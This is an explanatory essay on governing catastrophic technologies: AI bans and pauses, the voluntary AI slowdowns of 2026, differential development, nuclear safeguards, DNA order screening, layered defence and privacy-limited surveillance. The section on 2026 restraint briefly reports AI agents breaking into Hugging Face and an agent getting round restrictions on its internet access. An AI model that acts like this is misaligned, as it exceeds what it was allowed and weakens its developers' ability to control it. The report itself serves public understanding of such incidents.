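A government that bans advanced AI might exempt its own armed forces. Bostrom expects this to shift work from civilian to military projects, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. The people running those projects might also be less skilled at making AI safe. The exemption would also increase the risk of a coup, because a small armed group with a legal right to secrecy would have the most powerful systems. A national ban could therefore concentrate power even without surveillance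 of ordinary citizens.

An international ban that also covered armies could avoid this, but only if countries could inspect each other's military sites. Bostrom thinks tight worldwide enforcement would reduce the danger of secret or military projects, but make the ban more likely to become permanent or lead towards global totalitarianism. Looser enforcement would reduce those two risks but increase the danger of secret or military projects, so weakening a ban isn't enough to make it safer.

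Bostrom also describes how a ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Each time the ban was due to end, officials might decide to wait a little longer. Competition would normally end the delay, but a single international authority would have no competitors.

He thinks a pause by one leading company is less dangerous because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though that might take only a few months. Two leading countries could agree to stop their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the main data centres were idle. That would require much less control than an indefinite ban on research, but would leave less time to solve difficult problems.

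### Voluntary restraint in 2026

By early October 2026 nothing like the MIRI treaty existed, but some companies had slowed down voluntarily. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

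OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions delayed the company's work and probably lost it money, but they involved no state coercion, because OpenAI was instructing its own staff about its own computers.

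On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised the same. Neither Amodei's essay nor *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees, could compel anyone to slow down. Coordination would become coercive only if somebody could punish companies that refused.

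At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would break no law but might lose the government's goodwill, which could matter a great deal if it wanted public contracts.

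The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI either. According to Axios, the American government announced on 25 September a continuing dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The channel might prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but it doesn't let either country inspect the other's data centres, as the MIRI treaty would.

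Barnett's argument is about a ban that lasts for decades and is enforced on people who want to break it. Companies chose the pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks or had no announced end date. These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without police forcing it to, at least after a serious accident, but not that all developers would stop, or that any of them would wait twenty years while the technology became cheap enough for others to build.

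Competition had already weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. On 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its model, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first. This fits Barnett's view that voluntary restraint cannot hold everyone back for long. But these events don't show whether a government would need to watch ordinary people to enforce a ban, because no government tried to enforce one.

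A later ban might have to be more intrusive than one that began now. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to stop anyone from training dangerous systems, and warn that once such a system exists, governments would have to control its use as well. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. Somebody who stole a copy of such a system could use it without training anything, so limits on training would no longer be enough.

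## Can risk be lowered without sweeping control?

Governments can make dangerous technologies safer without watching everyone. They can encourage protective inventions, guard the few materials that a weapon requires, prepare to contain and survive disasters, and limit what their surveillance systems can do. Bostrom thinks partial measures like these are sensible but doubts that they could protect people from every possible technology.

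### Protective technology first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This makes sense even if somebody will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention still matters. A vaccine is much more useful before an engineered germ appears than ten years afterwards. Bostrom would promote air filters, outbreak monitoring and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

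Suppose a weapon will appear in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, and that each year between them carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ten-year gap then carries an 18 per cent risk. If researchers finished the defence five years sooner, the risk would fall to 10 per cent. If governments also delayed the weapon by five years, there would be no gap.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a similar programme, which he defines in *d/acc* (2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He fears that advanced AI could destroy humanity or leave it permanently powerless, so he favours protection that doesn't depend on a central authority. A worldwide network of cameras wouldn't meet his standard, though it might satisfy Bostrom's principle because it could protect people.

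People already manage fire mainly through protection, such as fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes. As Nielsen points out in *Which Future?* (2026), nobody tries to invent a match that can't burn down a house. By 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety, nearly 2 per cent of its national income. Nielsen thinks people might one day protect buildings against germs in the same way. He notes that secure laboratory space costs only a small multiple of the price of ordinary property in San Francisco.

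Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. They may be too pessimistic about contagious germs, since a defence doesn't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect three others, filters and masks that prevented 70 per cent of infections would cut that number to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. The same measures would not stop a germ that normally spread from each person to eight others, because each would still infect 2.4 people on average.

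Defences also need funding. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when the customer suffers the harm, as in a plane crash, and badly when the harm falls on other people. A landlord who installs air filters pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the building who avoid catching diseases from his tenants. Protective technology may therefore need subsidies or building codes. A building code is a form of control, but inspectors can enforce it without monitoring what tenants say or do.

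It can be hard to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. Nielsen observes that gene therapy requires viruses that evade the immune system, which a maker of biological weapons would also want. People can also learn the skills for an attack by doing defensive research. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on defences against anthrax and had helped with the investigation. He died before a trial.

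Neither Bostrom's principle nor d/acc can protect people from a danger that has no defence. If the weapon in the example had no defence, the 2 per cent annual risk would continue indefinitely, and the chance of a catastrophe within the next 100 years would be 80 per cent. Delaying the weapon by five years would reduce that only to 78 per cent. Bostrom accepts this limit, though he thinks a delay could still help if civilisation were getting better at handling such dangers. Buterin, who doesn't rely on defence alone, has suggested giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

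### Guarding a bottleneck

Governments can sometimes control an ingredient of a weapon even when they can't defend against the weapon itself. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, knew such a simple way to make a bomb that he didn't want to describe it. At least two people later produced plausible designs of their own. But nobody can build such a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments can guard those materials instead of watching everyone who understands physics.

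The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was the most ambitious plan for lowering nuclear risk without sweeping control. Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, led the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal chaired a board of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers rejected a system in which countries would run their own nuclear plants and inspectors would check them. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the inspectors would have to guess each government's intentions.

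Instead, an international authority would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, while countries could still do research and operate safer reactors. If a country began mining uranium on its own, everyone would know it was breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs, and would have time to respond before that country could build many bombs.

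Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The plan's drafters had overestimated how scarce uranium was and how easily engineers could make nuclear fuel useless for weapons, but the plan failed because neither side would trust the other during the transition. A similar plan for another technology could fail for the same reason.

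The world later adopted a system close to the one Lilienthal's advisers had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons may run their own plants if they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, install cameras and seal containers. They aim to notice quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, go missing.

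Inspectors have difficulty accounting for all the plutonium at a large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on measurements alone. They can also miss plants that a country has not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme while they were inspecting its declared facilities. Many countries have since accepted stricter rules that give inspectors access to more places.

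Inspectors also cannot force a country to cooperate. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. For months, inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. Those efforts depend on a bottleneck, the difficulty of enriching uranium. Bostrom warns that any method of enriching it with less energy or in a smaller building would make secret programmes easier. AI chips may be a similar bottleneck for now, but better algorithms would weaken it. In the "easy nukes" scenario, there would be no such bottleneck.

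### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies by post. Bostrom suggests leaving this work to a small number of closely monitored companies, so that individuals don't have their own DNA-making machines. The companies could then refuse to make DNA from dangerous germs, and few other people would notice any restriction.

Many DNA synthesis companies already screen their orders. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, did about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. They had volunteered to check their customers and compare each order with a database of dangerous germs. If an unauthorised customer ordered something too similar to a listed germ, they would refuse and tell the police. But this provides less than 80 per cent of the protection that screening by every company would, because a customer refused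 by one company can try another that doesn't screen.

Tests have also found gaps at companies that do screen orders. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so it didn't show that any would be harmful.

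The law does little to close these gaps. In 2024 the US government issued rules that would require federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve it.

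Compulsory screening would help, but software that looks for known germs may not recognise a new one. Nielsen points out that the database could also help an attacker, because it lists the most dangerous possibilities. If small DNA-making machines become cheap and capable enough, people may no longer need to order DNA. Governments could require screening software inside the machines, though owners might find ways to disable it.

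### Several layers of defence

A dangerous germ might still get past the companies, so governments also need to be able to contain an outbreak and recover from it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience helps enough people survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover.

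The chance of extinction from a particular danger is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. If each of these chances is one in ten, *p* is one in 1,000.

No single layer of defense has to be nearly perfect, which is good news for anyone who fears strict control. If the police alone had to stop 8,000 germ attacks, they could miss only about one in 76,000, but if doctors could contain nine out of ten releases, the police could miss one in 7,600.

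Halving any of the three probabilities halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending money wherever the next halving is cheapest. The cheap improvements to any one layer eventually run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three. A large asteroid is an exception. Once it hit, almost nothing could stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go towards deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

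All three layers will fail together far more often than one time in 1,000 if they share a weakness. Suppose the world is in a severe crisis, such as a major war, 5 per cent of the time. In a crisis each layer fails nine times in ten, because governments stop sharing information, hospitals are full and food stocks are low. At other times each layer fails just under 6 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails one time in ten on average, but all three now fail together about one time in 27.

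| Assumption | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.10% |
| Crisis 5% of the time | 3.66% |
| The same, with half as many failures outside a crisis | 3.65% |
| The same, with crises half as common | 1.84% |

If a danger tested these defences once a decade, the chance of extinction over a century would be 1 per cent with independent layers and 31 per cent with the shared weakness. Making each layer more reliable in ordinary times would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the crises. Preventing wars, or keeping hospitals and food supplies working during them, would reduce the risk much more.

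Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an aviation example of a shared cause. In March 1977 a bomb closed an airport in the Canary Islands, and controllers diverted its flights to Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the taxiway there, so other planes had to taxi along the runway. One jumbo jet hit another while taking off, killing 583 people. The bomb had removed the usual separation between planes taxiing and planes taking off, though it damaged neither jet.

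The formula also leaves out how layers affect one another, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment. Another problem is that an intelligent enemy could study people's plans for survival and defeat them. If a disaster, such as the creation of a large black hole on the Earth's surface, were certain to kill everyone as soon as it started, *g* and *e* would both be 1. Prevention that failed one time in ten would then leave a one in ten chance of extinction.

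### Surveillance with built-in limits

Most prevention requires detecting danger, but that doesn't always require knowing much about the people involved. A smoke alarm monitors a bedroom all night without recording who sleeps there. A radiation detector at a port can check every container and keep no record of the harmless ones.

Deleting records protects privacy but makes it harder to investigate an attack. Nielsen reports that members of the DNA consortium keep customers' orders for at least eight years and need not encrypt them. A hacker could therefore learn a great deal about the customers' research. Nielsen describes a proposal to encrypt the orders. If a new germ caused an outbreak, investigators could check whether it matched any past order. If it did, an independent authority could release the key needed to identify the customer, much as a judge issues a search warrant. A collaboration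 called SecureDNA has built a prototype that uses some of these ideas.

Nuclear inspectors could use a similar method to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. The country that owns the warhead secretly loads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. When the inspectors test a genuine warhead, the two patterns cancel out and the inspectors see a uniform result. A fake would leave a visible pattern. To prevent cheating, the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on one they already trust.

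Nielsen calls his goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance that can prevent catastrophes while preserving liberal values. He would use encryption to limit what each institution can learn, and give institutions reasons to check one another. He considers it a last resort, and wrote in 2026 that nobody yet knows how to achieve it in general.

Besides raising privacy problems, surveillance may miss a danger because the watcher does not understand what he sees. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century general visiting the Manhattan Project. The general would realise from its size and secrecy that it was important, but would have no idea why anyone wanted to separate so much uranium. Software that looks for known dangers could likewise fail to recognise a new weapon. Collecting more information about everyone might help, but would also make the system more useful to a tyrant.

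### Would the limits survive an emergency?

Legal limits often give way in an emergency, because the people who enforce them are frightened too. The court orders behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records expired about every 90 days, but judges renewed them for years, sitting in secret and usually hearing only the government's side. Congress also extended Section 215, the legal basis for the orders, several times. Its expiry date in 2015 helped to end bulk collection, but by then the public knew about the program.

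Outside auditors need protection as well. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was independent enough to report that the telephone programme achieved very little. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its members, which left it with too few to open new investigations.

Dividing authority among several bodies has the same weakness as layered defence. If three bodies must all approve a new use of a surveillance system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing, an improper use gets through one time in 1,000. After a terrible attack, each might have a 90 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing, and an improper use would get through 73 per cent of the time.

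Encryption may be a more durable safeguard, because a government can't read encrypted data just by passing a law. Under a technique called secret sharing, seven institutions in different countries could each hold part of a key, and any five of them could unlock the data together. A government that seized the two or three parts within its reach would learn nothing from them. But it could threaten the people holding the other parts, as Nielsen warns, or install new equipment without encryption.

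Bostrom argues that a carefully designed system might reduce the risk of totalitarianism even if it carried some risk itself, because a government that already had one would be less likely to build something worse in a panic. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis in which a government without such a system would hurriedly build one, and a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to permanent tyranny. The total risk of tyranny is then 3 per cent. Building a careful system in advance would be safer if it carried a 2 per cent risk and prevented the panic. But if its safeguards collapsed in half of all crises, with the same 10 per cent risk of tyranny each time, the total risk would rise to about 3.5 per cent, which is higher than the risk without the system.

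Limits on monitoring are most likely to survive if the equipment is of little use for other purposes. A tyrant who took over a DNA screening service could find out what laboratories were ordering, and one who took over a nuclear inspectorate could find out where the uranium was, but neither could find out who had criticised him in private. He could use the tags in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon for that as soon as somebody changed the software.
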